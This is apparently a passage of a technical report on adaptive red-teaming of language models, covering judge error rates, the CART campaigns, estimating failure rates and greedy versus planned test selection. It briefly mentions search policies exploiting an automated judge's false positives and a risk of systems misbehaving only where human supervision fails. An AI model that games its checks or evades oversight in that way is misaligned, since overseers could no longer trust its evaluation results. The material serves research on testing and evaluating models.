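A judge can miss real failures and can flag acceptable responses. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable responses that it flags. Suppose that one per cent of responses are failures, the sensitivity is 90 per cent and the false-positive rate is 2 per cent. In 10,000 tests:

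- The target model produces 100 real failures, and the judge flags 90 of them.
- It produces 9,900 acceptable responses, and the judge flags 198 of them.
- Of the 288 flagged responses, 90 are real failures, or about 31 per cent.

Most of the reported failures are mistakes, even though the judge is right about 98 per cent of all responses. The reported failure rate is also nearly three times the true one. As Chouldechova and colleagues write it, the expected rate of flagged responses is

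$$r = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true failure rate, TPR is the sensitivity and FPR is the false-positive rate. Rearranging gives $\alpha = (r - \mathrm{FPR})/(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})$, which recovers the one per cent here.

This correction works only if the tester knows the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from responses that people have also labelled, and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the final confidence interval. That uncertainty can be large. If the judge flags four of 200 responses that people labelled acceptable, the estimated false-positive rate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 5 per cent. At 3 per cent, which is within that interval, false positives alone could explain all 288 flagged responses.

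Real judges can be far less accurate than the one in this example. The ensemble of judges chosen for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4 per cent of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9 per cent of safe ones. It had the best balance of the ensembles tested, and its designers had accepted more false alarms to reduce missed hazards. If only one per cent of responses were hazardous and these error rates still applied, about 2 per cent of the flagged responses would be hazardous.

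*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on responses to harmful requests. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was harder to judge than a whole campaign would be, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. But an adaptive policy runs more tests in response to flagged responses, so errors among them matter most to it.

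Suppose a testing policy can choose between two groups of questions. In the first, the assistant invents a policy 5 per cent of the time, and the judge has 90 per cent sensitivity and a one per cent false-positive rate. In the second, the assistant quotes the real policy at length and never invents anything, but the judge wrongly flags 20 per cent of these responses as inventions. The judge will flag about 5.5 per cent of responses in the first group and 20 per cent in the second. A testing policy that maximises flagged responses will therefore learn to choose the second group, where 100 tests produce about 20 reported failures, all of them false positives.

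Lookahead does not protect against this. A belief model fitted to the judge's verdicts predicts where the judge will flag a failure, so a planner may give up immediate gains to find a large cluster of the judge's mistakes. The tester needs evidence that doesn't come from the judge, such as human checks on a random sample of flagged responses from each group. Multiplying each group's flag rate by the share of flags that people confirm gives about 4.5 per cent for the first group and zero for the second, which reverses the policy's ranking of the two groups. A single correction for the whole campaign would miss this because the judge's error rate differs between the groups.

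Repeated sampling can exploit the judge's errors in the same way, since each extra response gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack method with the highest judged success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false positives. However, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that false positives often affected repeated sampling less than single attempts, because most runs contained several harmful responses. Several flagged responses to one request are stronger evidence of a real failure than one. If each has a 31 per cent chance of being real and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five is real is about 85 per cent. But a judge that misclassifies one response may misclassify similar ones for the same reason, in which case the other four add little evidence.

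Adding more automated judges may not help either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes behaviours on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### How verdicts steer CART

In CART, the judge's verdicts influence both what the next test targets and how another model writes it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the system starts each round by choosing one of 12 risk categories and a testing strategy, then looks for a related benchmark case to build on. The model that writes the test is told to make it different from recent and high-scoring ones. The judge decides whether the response is a failure and rates its severity, among other things, and the system calculates a risk score from these ratings.

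The early rounds cover every category. Later rounds choose categories mostly by Thompson sampling from the counts of judged failures. This sampling ignores severity, so it is aimed at finding more failures, not more severe ones. Severity does affect the risk score, which the reports also use to rank failures. The judge's confidence makes up 20 per cent of that score, so a mistake by the judge scores higher when the judge is confident.

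In one run of 99 rounds, the initial scan took 12 rounds and found no failures. The first failure came in round 13, and 58 of the 87 rounds after the scan went to the two categories that appeared weakest. If the judge had mistakenly reported failures in a category, the campaign would have sent more tests there in the same way.

The same judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored both CART and static replay. CART's adaptive campaign had higher overall failure rates than replay, but not a higher risk score for every ability. On tests of whether Kimi K2.6 followed the right instructions, the average risk score was 0.17 out of 5 for CART and 0.52 for replay. The two methods used different tests, so neither score is a clean measure of that ability.

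Zhang and colleagues then ran CART against Kimi K2.6 with every pairing of seven test-writers and seven judges, 49 campaigns in all. The judged failure rate ranged from 8.1 to 77.0 per cent. The average for each writer across all judges ranged from 12.7 per cent for Gemini to 57.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. The average for each judge across all writers ranged only from 17.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 28.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. They calculate that the choice of writer accounts for 73.9 per cent of the variation, the choice of judge for 5.6 per cent, and the particular pairing for 20.5 per cent. Because they ran only one campaign per pairing, the 20.5 per cent also includes chance variation.

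One unusually productive writer, GPT-5.5, dominates these figures. Without it as a writer, the shares are about 40 per cent for the writer, 22 per cent for the judge and 38 per cent for the pairing and chance together. The failure rate on GPT-5.5's tests also depended heavily on the judge, at 27.7 per cent under Claude and 77.0 per cent under Gemini.

On the stored responses, the same judges had differed by at most 5.5 percentage points. The much wider gap in the adaptive campaigns could mean that the judges steered the writer toward different weaknesses, or that they disagreed more about the new responses. To separate these explanations, all seven judges would have to score the responses from every campaign. Zhang and colleagues had six other models review the 282 cases from one campaign, in which Kimi had written, answered and judged the tests. The reviewers agreed with the verdict 98.9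 per cent of the time. This is evidence against widespread disagreement in that campaign, but the GPT-5.5 campaigns had no such review, and different models can make the same mistakes.

### Why a hunt for failures does not measure their frequency

The failure rate of an adaptive campaign depends on which questions the policy selects. Suppose a pool of 1,000 equally common questions contains ten that cause failures, so the true rate is one per cent. Eight of the ten are among 100 questions that look suspicious, and two are among the other 900. If a tester draws half the tests from each group, choosing at random within the group, about 4.1 per cent will fail. If all the tests come from the suspicious group, 8 per cent will.

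A longer campaign does not remove this bias. In the seven CART campaigns with GPT-5.5 as the writer, the average failure rate was 57.7 per cent after 225 tests and 57.8 per cent after 285. Yet the individual campaigns had settled at rates between 27.7 and 77.0 per cent for the same target model. Each rate was a stable result of one combination of writer, judge and search.

None of this makes the failures less useful. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming as an "existence proof", which produces examples of bad behaviour, from red-teaming as measurement. For an existence proof, it does not matter how the tester found the example, as long as the failure is real.

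A tester can recover the true rate from an uneven sample if the probability of choosing each question is known. Each result then gets a weight equal to the question's share of ordinary use divided by its share of the tests. In the example, suspicious questions are 10 per cent of the pool and 50 per cent of the tests, so their weight is 0.2. The others have a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The expected weighted rate is

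$$0.5 \times 0.08 \times 0.2 \;+\; 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{900} \times 1.8 = 0.01,$$

which is the true rate. The method requires every question to have some chance of selection. A policy that always takes the highest-scoring candidate gives all the others a chance of zero, and no weight can make up for that. When a language model writes the tests, nobody knows the probability of each one, or how common it would be in ordinary use.

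### Estimating the rate while searching

A belief model offers another way to combine the two aims. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, use one Gaussian process both to estimate a model's failure rate and to find its failures. Where possible, they fit it in advance to other models' results, so that it already knows which questions models tend to fail together. All results update the same belief model, but each aim has its own rule for choosing tests:

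- To estimate the rate, the system picks the question that will most reduce the variance of the estimated average.
- To find failures, it first keeps only the questions whose predicted score, plus an allowance for uncertainty, reaches the failure threshold. From these it picks the one with the most uncertain prediction.

Both rules are greedy. The rule for estimation needs no feedback, because the variance does not depend on the answers, as in the earlier example with Gaussian noise. *ProEval* therefore leaves open how a planner should divide one budget between the two aims.

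The table gives the error in Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimated failure rate, in percentage points, after testing the model on one per cent of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Random tests, simple average | Random tests, belief model | Chosen tests, belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| ToxicChat | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

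On StrategyQA and ToxicChat, nearly all the improvement came from the other models' results and little or none from choosing the tests. On the law questions, most of the improvement came from choosing the tests. *ProEval* reports that its method needs 8 to 65 times fewer tests than its competitors to come within one percentage point of the true rate. Recognising that point required the answers to the whole benchmark, which a tester in a real campaign would not have, so the tester would not know when to stop.

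The method also depends on relevant earlier results. A version that used only general-purpose text embeddings to relate the questions had an error of 12.8 points on StrategyQA, twice that of a simple average of random tests. A tester using newly written red-teaming prompts would be closer to this situation, because there are no results from other models on those prompts.

The gains were clearer for finding failures. When the system chose 100 questions from a fixed pool, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48 per cent of them on StrategyQA and 30 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 17.3 and 7.0 per cent of random questions. But both benchmarks have known answers, so the results give little evidence about failures that only a fallible judge can recognise.

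*ProEval*'s estimate can be wrong if its belief model is wrong. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also use predictions from earlier models, but their guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor. They construct a *confidence sequence*, a range for the true rate that the tester updates after every test. With 95 per cent probability, the range contains the true rate throughout the campaign. The tester can therefore choose questions based on earlier results, and stop at any time, without losing the guarantee. An ordinary confidence interval has its 95 per cent guarantee only if the tester fixes the number of tests in advance.

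One of their two constructions works like a betting game. Let $N$ be the number of questions in the pool, $\hat p_i$ the predicted chance of failure on question $i$, and $q_t(i)$ the chance of choosing that question for test $t$. If the choice falls on question $I$ and the result is $y_t$, that single test gives the estimate

$$\Phi_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat p_i + \frac{y_t - \hat p_I}{N\, q_t(I)}.$$

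The first term is the predicted failure rate, and the second corrects it for prediction error, giving more weight to questions that were unlikely to be selected. On average, the estimate equals the true rate.

For each candidate rate $m$, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after every test by $1 + \lambda_t(\Phi_t - m)$, where $\lambda_t$ is a bet the tester places before seeing the result. If $m$ is the true rate, the game is fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester discards every candidate whose stake reaches 20, and the rest form the 95 per cent range.

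Keeping the guarantee means that the range narrows slowly when some questions are much more likely to be chosen than others. In a pool of 1,000, suppose that one question has a predicted failure chance near zero and a one-in-10,000 chance of being chosen. If the system chooses it and the model fails, the correction is about 10, although no failure rate can exceed 1. The bets have to be small enough to allow for such jumps, and smaller bets narrow the range more slowly. In Hsu and Shekhar's simulations, no selection rule was best throughout, and choosing questions uniformly at random remained competitive in all five practical settings they tried with the betting method. The selection rule that finds the most failures may therefore be a poor choice for estimating their rate.

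The range also covers only the rate of judged failures, which may differ from the rate of actual failures. If the judge has a 2 per cent false-positive rate, more tests will narrow the range but won't correct for the false positives.

### What zero failures in 300 tests can show

Suppose a tester draws 300 inputs at random from ordinary use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $S$, the probability of this result is $(1-S)^{300}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $S$ is about one per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about one per cent. The Beta calculation gives nearly the same answer. If the tester considered every rate equally likely beforehand, their belief after 300 acceptable responses is Beta(1, 301), with 95 per cent of its probability below 0.99 per cent.

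If the judge misses one failure in ten, the limit rises to about 1.1 per cent. A judge with a 2 per cent false-positive rate should wrongly flag about six of 300 acceptable responses. It would flag none in only about one such series in 400, so a result with no flags would be a reason to check the judge.

Random testing requires too many tests to confirm very low failure rates. Showing in the same way that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists estimating such low probabilities as an open problem. The main risk it describes is a system that misbehaves only in the rare cases where human supervision will predictably fail.

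The one per cent limit does not follow if a policy chose the 300 tests. In the customer-service example, we would learn no more from 300 refund questions than from one, and nothing about warranties.

The same limit would hold if every chosen test had been at least as likely to fail as an average input, given the results before it. A run of 300 clean results would then be no more likely than under random testing. But this assumes the policy was searching in the right places, and a campaign that has found no failures offers little evidence of that. If the selection probabilities are known, a tester could instead use a weighted estimate or a confidence sequence. A tester could also set aside part of the budget for random tests and base the estimate on those alone, but this would leave fewer tests for the search.

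## When does greedy choice lose to planning, and when is it good enough?

A greedy policy can lose badly when the most useful test is one that cannot itself produce a failure. Suppose that the customer-service assistant should have ten policy documents, but one of them failed to load and the testers do not know which. They can ask:

- Ordinary questions. Each has a 0.3 chance of causing a failure, whatever happens on the others.
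- Questions about one of the ten documents. These form ten families. In the family whose document is missing, the assistant invents an answer with probability 0.9. In the other nine it always answers correctly.
- One diagnostic question, which asks the assistant to list its documents. The reply is never a failure, but it shows which document is missing.

With a budget of ten tests, a greedy policy uses ten ordinary questions and finds 3.0 failures on average. It skips the diagnostic question, which cannot cause a failure, and the families, because a question from a randomly chosen family has only a 0.09 chance of causing one. A planner starts with the diagnostic question, uses the other nine tests on the weak family, and finds an average of 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 failures.

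The planner would beat the greedy policy even without the diagnostic. It could try the families one after another until one produced a failure, then keep testing that one, finding 4.5 failures on average.

The diagnostic doesn't help when only one test is left. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) shows that when the goal is to count failures, greedy choice is always right on the last test, whatever the belief model. With two tests left, running the diagnostic first gives 0.9 expected failures, against 0.6 for greedy choice.

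### The price and reliability of the clue

Suppose the diagnostic uses as much of the budget as $c$ ordinary tests, perhaps because it needs a long agent run. With a budget of $N$ tests, planning beats greedy choice when

$$0.9\,(N - c) > 0.3\,N, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad N > 1.5\,c.$$

A planner that uses a four-test diagnostic finds more failures than the greedy policy in any campaign of more than six tests. If the diagnostic takes 20 tests, the campaign must be longer than 30. At every point before the 30th test, that planner has found fewer failures than the greedy policy, so a company that might cancel the campaign early has a reason to prefer the greedy policy.

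The clue may also be wrong. Suppose the diagnostic uses one test and names the right family only with probability $q$, and the planner spends all nine remaining tests on the family it names, whatever their results. The expected number of failures is then $8.1q$, which exceeds 3.0 only when $q$ is above about 0.37. This threshold rises to 0.67 for a campaign of two tests and falls to 0.34 for one of 100.

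This requirement is high largely because the planner never reconsiders the diagnosis. If $q$ is 0.37 and the first question in the named family gets a correct answer, the chance that the diagnosis was right falls to about 6 per cent. A planner that then goes back to ordinary questions finds $2.4 + 5.22q$ failures on average, or 4.3 when $q$ is 0.37. It beats the greedy policy whenever $q$ exceeds 0.115, which is only slightly above the 0.1 that comes from picking one of the ten families at random.

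### How far ahead is far enough?

A common compromise is to plan as if the campaign would end after the next $\ell$ tests, run the first of them, and then plan again. Greedy choice is the case $\ell = 1$. In the original example, planning with $\ell = 2$ is enough to reveal the value of the diagnostic.

Suppose the diagnosis takes four separate tests, and the first three reveal nothing until the fourth is complete. The earlier inequality applies with $\ell$ in place of $N$, so the policy starts the diagnosis only if it looks more than six tests ahead. Exact lookahead of that length is infeasible for most problems, because the number of cases grows exponentially with each test. With 1,000 candidates, looking three tests ahead already involves about 8 billion cases. *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2017) puts the practical limit at about three tests. A policy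 with that limit would ask ordinary questions throughout a campaign of 100 tests and find 30 failures, while the full planner would find about 86.

Garnett and colleagues prove that such losses have no upper limit. For any two lookahead lengths $\ell < m$ and any factor $k$, there is a search problem in which the $m$-step policy finds more than $k$ times as many failures as the $\ell$-step policy.

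Their proof relies on groups of questions that either all cause failures or all do not. A policy that looks $\ell$ tests ahead can't see the difference between a group of $\ell$ questions and a much larger one, since it never imagines collecting more than $\ell$ failures. For a concrete case, consider a pool of about a million questions and a budget of 1,000 tests:

- 1,000 single questions, each with a 0.01 chance of causing a failure.
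- 1,000 families of 1,000 questions each. With probability 0.009, every question in a family causes a failure, and otherwise none does.

The expected number of failures is 0.01 for a single question and 0.009 for a family question, so the greedy policy tests all the single questions and finds ten failures on average. A two-step policy also counts the next test, which gives a family question a value of 2 × 0.009 + 0.991 × 0.01 = 0.028 and a single question only 0.02. It tries one family after another until it reaches a bad one, and finds about 890 failures.

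Two-step lookahead fails in the same way if we replace each single question with a pair that shares its result. It then prefers the pairs and finds about 20 failures, while a three-step policy still finds about 890. For any lookahead length, we can build a problem that defeats it.

### Why no efficient policy can promise to come close

A planner can try to avoid this by approximating the rest of the campaign instead of enumerating it, but no fast approximation works well in every case. Jiang and colleagues prove, as their main result, that no polynomial-time policy can guarantee any constant fraction of the failures that the best policy would find, not even one per cent. A policy is polynomial-time if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

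The proof hides a clue to the location of a large treasure. Nguyen and Garnett give a full version of it. One case of their construction has about 4.3 billion questions and a budget of 512 tests:

- **The treasure.** There are 65,536 families of 512 questions. In exactly one family every question causes a failure, and in the others none does.
- **The clue.** The results of 256 particular questions encode the number of the bad family as 16 binary digits.
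- **The decoys.** Almost all the remaining questions are independent of everything else. They have the same 0.29 chance of causing a failure as the clue questions, so the two kinds look identical.

Sixteen clue questions, in eight pairs, encode each digit. A pair is "on" if either of its questions causes a failure, which happens half the time. The digit is 1 if an odd number of pairs are on and 0 otherwise. A tester who knows seven of the eight pairs still knows nothing about the digit, because the last pair is equally likely to be on or off. Partial progress on the clue therefore gains the tester nothing. Testing the families directly also gives no hint about which questions belong to the clue.

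The belief model contains the whole arrangement, but a policy can only use it to compute how likely a given input is to fail, given certain results. With unlimited computing time, the best policy can check, for every possible set of eight questions, whether failures on them would change the odds for some family. Only clue questions have that effect. This check takes on the order of 10^72 calculations but no tests. The policy then uses 256 tests to read the clue and 256 on inputs that are certain to fail. It finds about 331 failures in total, including those among the clue questions.

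A policy with realistic computing time has almost no chance of considering the right set. It can do little better than run tests that each have a 0.29 chance of finding a failure, for a total of about 150 failures. The gap widens as the construction grows. With a budget of 131,072 tests, the best policy finds about 65,900 failures, while one with realistic computing time finds about 710.

Golovin and Krause (2010) prove in *Adaptive Submodularity* that, in similar treasure hunts, an efficient policy can fall far short of the best one even with a test budget many times larger, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

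These theorems rule out a universal guarantee, but they don't favour either greedy choice or practical planning. In the hidden-clue problem, a greedy policy does about as well as any planner that could run on a real computer. The problem is also contrived. Failures of language models may well cluster among similar inputs, where one result is direct evidence about its neighbours, and nobody has shown that the locations of failures are encoded as they are in this problem.

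### When greedy choice has a guarantee

In all these examples, a result makes some other test more valuable than it was before. If that never happens, a greedy policy cannot do very badly. Golovin and Krause turn this into a precise condition. Let

$$\Delta(x \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{y\mid x,h}\big[g(h,x,y)\big]$$

be the expected immediate gain from test $x$ after history $h$. The goal is *adaptive monotone* if $\Delta(x \mid h)$ is never negative, so that no test is expected to do harm. It is *adaptive submodular* if

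$$\Delta(x \mid h) \;\ge\; \Delta(x \mid h')$$

for every test $x$ and every pair of histories in which $h'$ contains all of $h$ and possibly more. In words, the expected gain from a test never rises as results come in. This is a version of diminishing returns for problems with feedback.

If both conditions hold, the greedy policy achieves on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best policy achieves with the same budget. Suppose the best policy would gain 10 over ten tests. Since gains never rise, some test must be worth at least 1 right now, and the greedy policy takes a test at least that good. The gap to the best policy is then at most 9. By the same argument, each later test closes at least a tenth of the remaining gap. After ten tests the gap is at most 10 × 0.9^10, or about 3.5, so the greedy policy has gained at least 6.5. For longer campaigns the guaranteed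 share falls toward 63 per cent.

A greedy policy with twice the budget gets at least 86 per cent of what the best policy achieves with the original one. The 63 per cent guarantee is also the best possible for any efficient method across this whole class of problems, unless P = NP. An efficient planner may still do better in a particular campaign.

The greedy policy got 3.0 out of 8.1, or 37 per cent, in the diagnostic example, so the condition must fail there. It fails because the diagnostic raises the chance of failure in the weak family from 0.09 to 0.9.

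Greedy choice can still work well when a goal violates the condition. Golovin and Krause give the example of a pool in which either every item is a hit or none is, with equal probability. The first test has an expected gain of one half, but after a hit every other test has a gain of 1, so the condition fails. All policies still find the same number of hits, because no test is better than another.

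### Which campaign goals meet the condition?

Whether the guarantee applies depends on the tester's goal and on how the results are related.

| Goal | Results independent of one another | Inputs share hidden weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failures | Guarantee holds, and greedy is optimal | No guarantee |
| Variety | Guarantee holds | No guarantee |
| Peak severity | Guarantee holds | No guarantee |
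| At least one failure | Guarantee holds, and greedy is optimal | Guarantee holds if each test returns only "failure" or "no failure" |

The entries for variety and severity in the middle column follow from a theorem of Golovin and Krause about independent results. When inputs share weaknesses, building diminishing returns into the goal does not restore the condition. Under the logarithmic score for variety, a first refund failure adds 0.69. In the earlier example it had a 0.35 chance of occurring, so the expected gain was 0.24. After that failure, the next refund question is certain to fail and adds 0.41, so the expected gain rises even though the reward for each further failure shrinks. Nguyen and Garnett prove that the hidden-clue theorem also covers this score.

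Finding at least one failure is easier. In *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) consider building a batch by choosing each item as if all the earlier ones were negative. Such a batch has a near-optimal chance of containing at least one hit, however the items are related. The same reasoning applies to a campaign that stops at its first failure. Every verdict before that is "no failure", so the policy in effect follows a fixed list of tests.

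This argument doesn't apply to the diagnostic, because its result gives more information than "no failure". With two tests, the greedy policy has a 51 per cent chance of finding at least one failure and the planner has a 90 per cent chance. With ten tests, the chances are 97 per cent and almost 100 per cent. A tester who needs only one example therefore loses almost nothing by being greedy in a ten-test campaign, but one who wants as many failures as possible would miss five of the eight that planning would find.

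If each possible explanation of the target model's behaviour determines the result of every test, then the total probability of the explanations ruled out so far is adaptive submodular, but information gain in general is not. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), which studies which measurements to take before making a prediction, finds that adaptive submodularity fails when observations complement each other. Suppose a weakness exists exactly when two tests give different results, and each result is equally likely to be a failure or not. The first test then reveals nothing about the weakness, and the second shows whether it exists. Each digit of the hidden clue worked the same way, with eight pairs.

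For fixed lists of tests, greedy choice has a weaker guarantee when diminishing returns hold only approximately. *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) describes the *submodularity ratio*, $\gamma$. This is the smallest ratio, over all sets of tests, of the sum of the tests' separate gains to their joint gain. Greedy choice achieves at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible value, which is 63 per cent when $\gamma = 1$ and 39 per cent when $\gamma = 0.5$. For the two complementary tests, the separate gains are zero and the joint gain is not, so $\gamma = 0$ and there is no guarantee.

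### What greedy choice loses in practice

Worst cases are a poor guide to typical losses. Two groups of experiments compare greedy policies with practical non-myopic ones that approximate the rest of the campaign as a single batch. The policies searched databases of papers, alloys and molecules for items with a desired property, and none of the experiments involved language models.

| What the policy searched for | Budget | Score | Greedy | Non-myopic | Gain |
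|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from one conference | 500 | Number found | 141 | 189 | 34% |
| Alloys that form metallic glass | 500 | Number found | 450 | 466 | 4% |
| Active compounds (average of 120 searches) | 500 | Number found | 289 | 303 | 5% |
| Papers from nine venues | 500 | Variety | 34.0 | 34.5 | 1% |
| Light-switchable molecules of 29 kinds | 100 | Variety | 8.7 | 13.9 | 60% |

The counts come from Jiang and colleagues and the variety scores from Nguyen and Garnett. In the alloy search, nine in ten of the greedy policy's tests were already hits, so even a perfect policy could have added only 50 finds. In the search for conference papers, fewer than three in ten greedy tests were hits. The largest gain came in the search with the most kinds of item to cover and the fewest tests.

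Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024), in *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, observe that greedy policies tend to get stuck in small groups of hits and miss larger ones elsewhere. A planner with a large budget can explore first, while enough tests remain to act on the results, and leave the likely hits for later, since they will still be there.

For the conference papers, the gain from planning rose from 20 per cent at 100 tests to 34 per cent at 500, then fell to 13 per cent at 900. For the alloys, it stayed between 2 and 4 per cent. A longer campaign leaves more tests in which to use what earlier ones revealed, but it also increases the chance that a greedy policy will make the same discoveries by luck.

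### Which red-teaming problems favour each policy?

| Feature of the problem | Favours greedy choice | Favours planning |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between failures | Isolated, or in families of similar size | A few large families that share a weakness |
| What a test reveals | Only its own verdict | Which other tests will fail |
| Budget | Short compared with the cost of a useful clue, or likely to be cut | Long compared with that cost, and secure |
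| Greedy success rate | Already high | Low, with better groups still hidden |
| Supply of promising ordinary tests | Plentiful | Scarce |
| Goal | At least one failure | Many failures, or many kinds |

The success rate already achieved limits how much planning can add. Zymet and colleagues' aggressive setting succeeded in 45 per cent of its tests against Llama-3-70B, so no policy could have raised the number of successes by more than a factor of 2.2. Khairy and colleagues' system found failures in only 7.1 per cent of its tests on meeting transcripts, which leaves room for a much larger improvement. A planner could achieve it only if those transcripts contain richer groups of failures that the system missed.

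The supply of ordinary tests matters because a planner gives up less by exploring when it has few good alternatives. Garnett and colleagues show this with three questions and two tests. Two of the questions are linked, so either both cause a failure, with probability $\varepsilon$, or neither does. The third is independent and causes a failure with a higher probability, $\delta$. Starting with a linked question finds $\varepsilon(1-\delta)$ more failures on average than starting with the independent one. This advantage is positive however small $\varepsilon$ is, because the independent question is still available for the second test. If we add a second independent question with the same probability $\delta$, the planner could instead use both tests on independent questions, and starting with a linked question is better only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\delta/(2-\delta)$. For $\delta = 0.3$,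 $\varepsilon$ must be above about 0.18.

A tester can partly check whether planning would help before the campaign starts. For each candidate and each possible result, the tester can use the belief model to recalculate every other candidate's chance of failure. With 1,000 candidates and two possible results, that takes about two million predictions. If one result would sharply raise the chance of failure for many other candidates, planning may beat greedy choice. This check would find the diagnostic question, but it would miss a clue spread over several tests, such as the eight pairs in the hidden-clue problem, because no single result in that problem changes the odds of finding the treasure.

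## How can a policy look ahead to the end of the budget without excessive computation?

A policy can look ahead to the end of a campaign with little computation if it considers every possible result of the next test and then treats all later tests as a single batch. *Efficient nonmyopic search* (ENS) does this. It comes from *active search*, where the aim is to use a limited number of tests to find as many members of a rare class as possible in a large pool, for example active drugs among ordinary molecules.

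Exact planning has no such shortcut, because the planner must find the best next test for every combination of earlier tests and results. With $n$ untested candidates and two possible results for each, every extra test multiplies the number of cases by about $2n$, so $b$ remaining tests produce on the order of $(2n)^b$ cases.

### How ENS scores a test

ENS removes the nested choices by assuming that, after the next result, the tester must choose all the remaining $b-1$ tests at once, before seeing any of their results.

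This makes the rest of the campaign easy to value. The expected number of failures from a fixed set of tests is the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the results are related. The best set is therefore the $b-1$ tests with the highest probabilities, which a computer can find by sorting. The score of test $x$ is

$$\mathrm{ENS}_b(x) = p + p\,S_1 + (1-p)\,S_0.$$

- $p$ is the probability that $x$ itself produces a failure, given the history.
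- $S_1$ is the sum of the $b-1$ highest probabilities among the other tests if $x$ produces a failure.
- $S_0$ is the same sum if $x$ produces an acceptable response.

The policy runs the test with the highest score, updates the belief model with the real result, and recalculates all the scores for the smaller remaining budget. It uses the batch only to calculate scores, so the real campaign still uses feedback after every test.

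In the Bellman equation, ENS replaces the value of the next history with the value of the best fixed list. If the belief model is correct, this estimate can be too low but never too high, because a tester who sees results along the way can do at least as well as one who doesn't. The estimate is exact for the last two tests, because at most one test remains after the next result, and there are no later choices to adapt. Jiang and colleagues point out that it would also be exact if the next result made all the remaining results independent of one another.

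To calculate these scores, ENS needs about two million predictions for 1,000 candidates, the same predictions as the earlier check for whether planning would help. It has to repeat them before every test, but their number doesn't grow exponentially with the budget.

### A worked example

Suppose that six tests are available:

- Test A has a 0.4 chance of producing a failure, and tests C and D have a 0.3 chance each. Their results tell the tester nothing about any other test.
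- Test B has a 0.2 chance, and so do two tests that closely resemble it. If B produces a failure, the chance for each of these neighbours rises to 0.8. Otherwise it drops to 0.05.

A greedy policy runs A first. With three tests left, the ENS scores of A and B are

$$\mathrm{ENS}_3(A) = 0.4 + (0.3 + 0.3) = 1.00,$$

$$\mathrm{ENS}_3(B) = 0.2 + 0.2\,(0.8 + 0.8) + 0.8\,(0.4 + 0.3) = 1.08.$$

ENS therefore runs B. If B produces a failure, the policy goes on to the neighbours, and if not, it returns to A and C. With two tests left, the order changes:

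$$\mathrm{ENS}_2(A) = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70,$$

$$\mathrm{ENS}_2(B) = 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.68.$$

Choosing B over A always lowers the expected failures on the current test by 0.2. With three tests left, it adds 0.28 to the expected total from the other two. With two left, it adds only 0.18 to the last one, which is less than the 0.2 lost.

In ENS, the probabilities and the number of tests left determine how much to explore, so the tester does not have to choose in advance a setting like the $\lambda$, $c$ or ε of the bandit rules.

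### What ENS can and cannot see

ENS counts the whole remaining budget, so it avoids some of the errors of a short fixed lookahead. In the example of the ten policy documents, the diagnostic question cannot produce a failure, but its ENS score with ten tests left is 0 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.1. An ordinary question scores 3.0, so ENS selects the diagnostic question first.

ENS has more trouble when the diagnosis takes four separate tests and the first three reveal nothing by themselves. It simulates only one result before it fixes the rest of the list, so the first part of the diagnosis looks like a wasted test. This hardly matters with ten families of questions and a budget of 100. ENS tries the families one after another until it finds the weak one, which gives about 85 failures on average, compared with 86 for the full planner. But with 1,000 families, a family question has only a 0.0009 chance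 of causing a failure and scores 29.8, while an ordinary question scores 30. ENS then asks only ordinary questions and finds 30 failures, although the four-part diagnosis would still lead to 86. The hardness theorems imply that any fast policy will do badly on some problems of this kind.

### How much did ENS gain in practice?

The alloy and drug searches described earlier used ENS as their non-myopic policy. For the alloy search, Jiang and colleagues used a database of 118,678 alloys, about 4 per cent of which can form metallic glass. Each search started from one known example, and the results are averages over 20 searches. The table shows the number of glass-forming alloys found at different points in the search. The last row comes from separate searches in which ENS planned to stop at that point.

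| Tests so far | 100 | 300 | 500 | 700 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 90.8 | 273 | 450 | 633 | 798 |
| ENS with a budget of 900 | 89.0 | 270 | 453 | 635 | 815 |
| ENS with a budget ending here | 94.5 | 279 | 466 | 645 | 815 |

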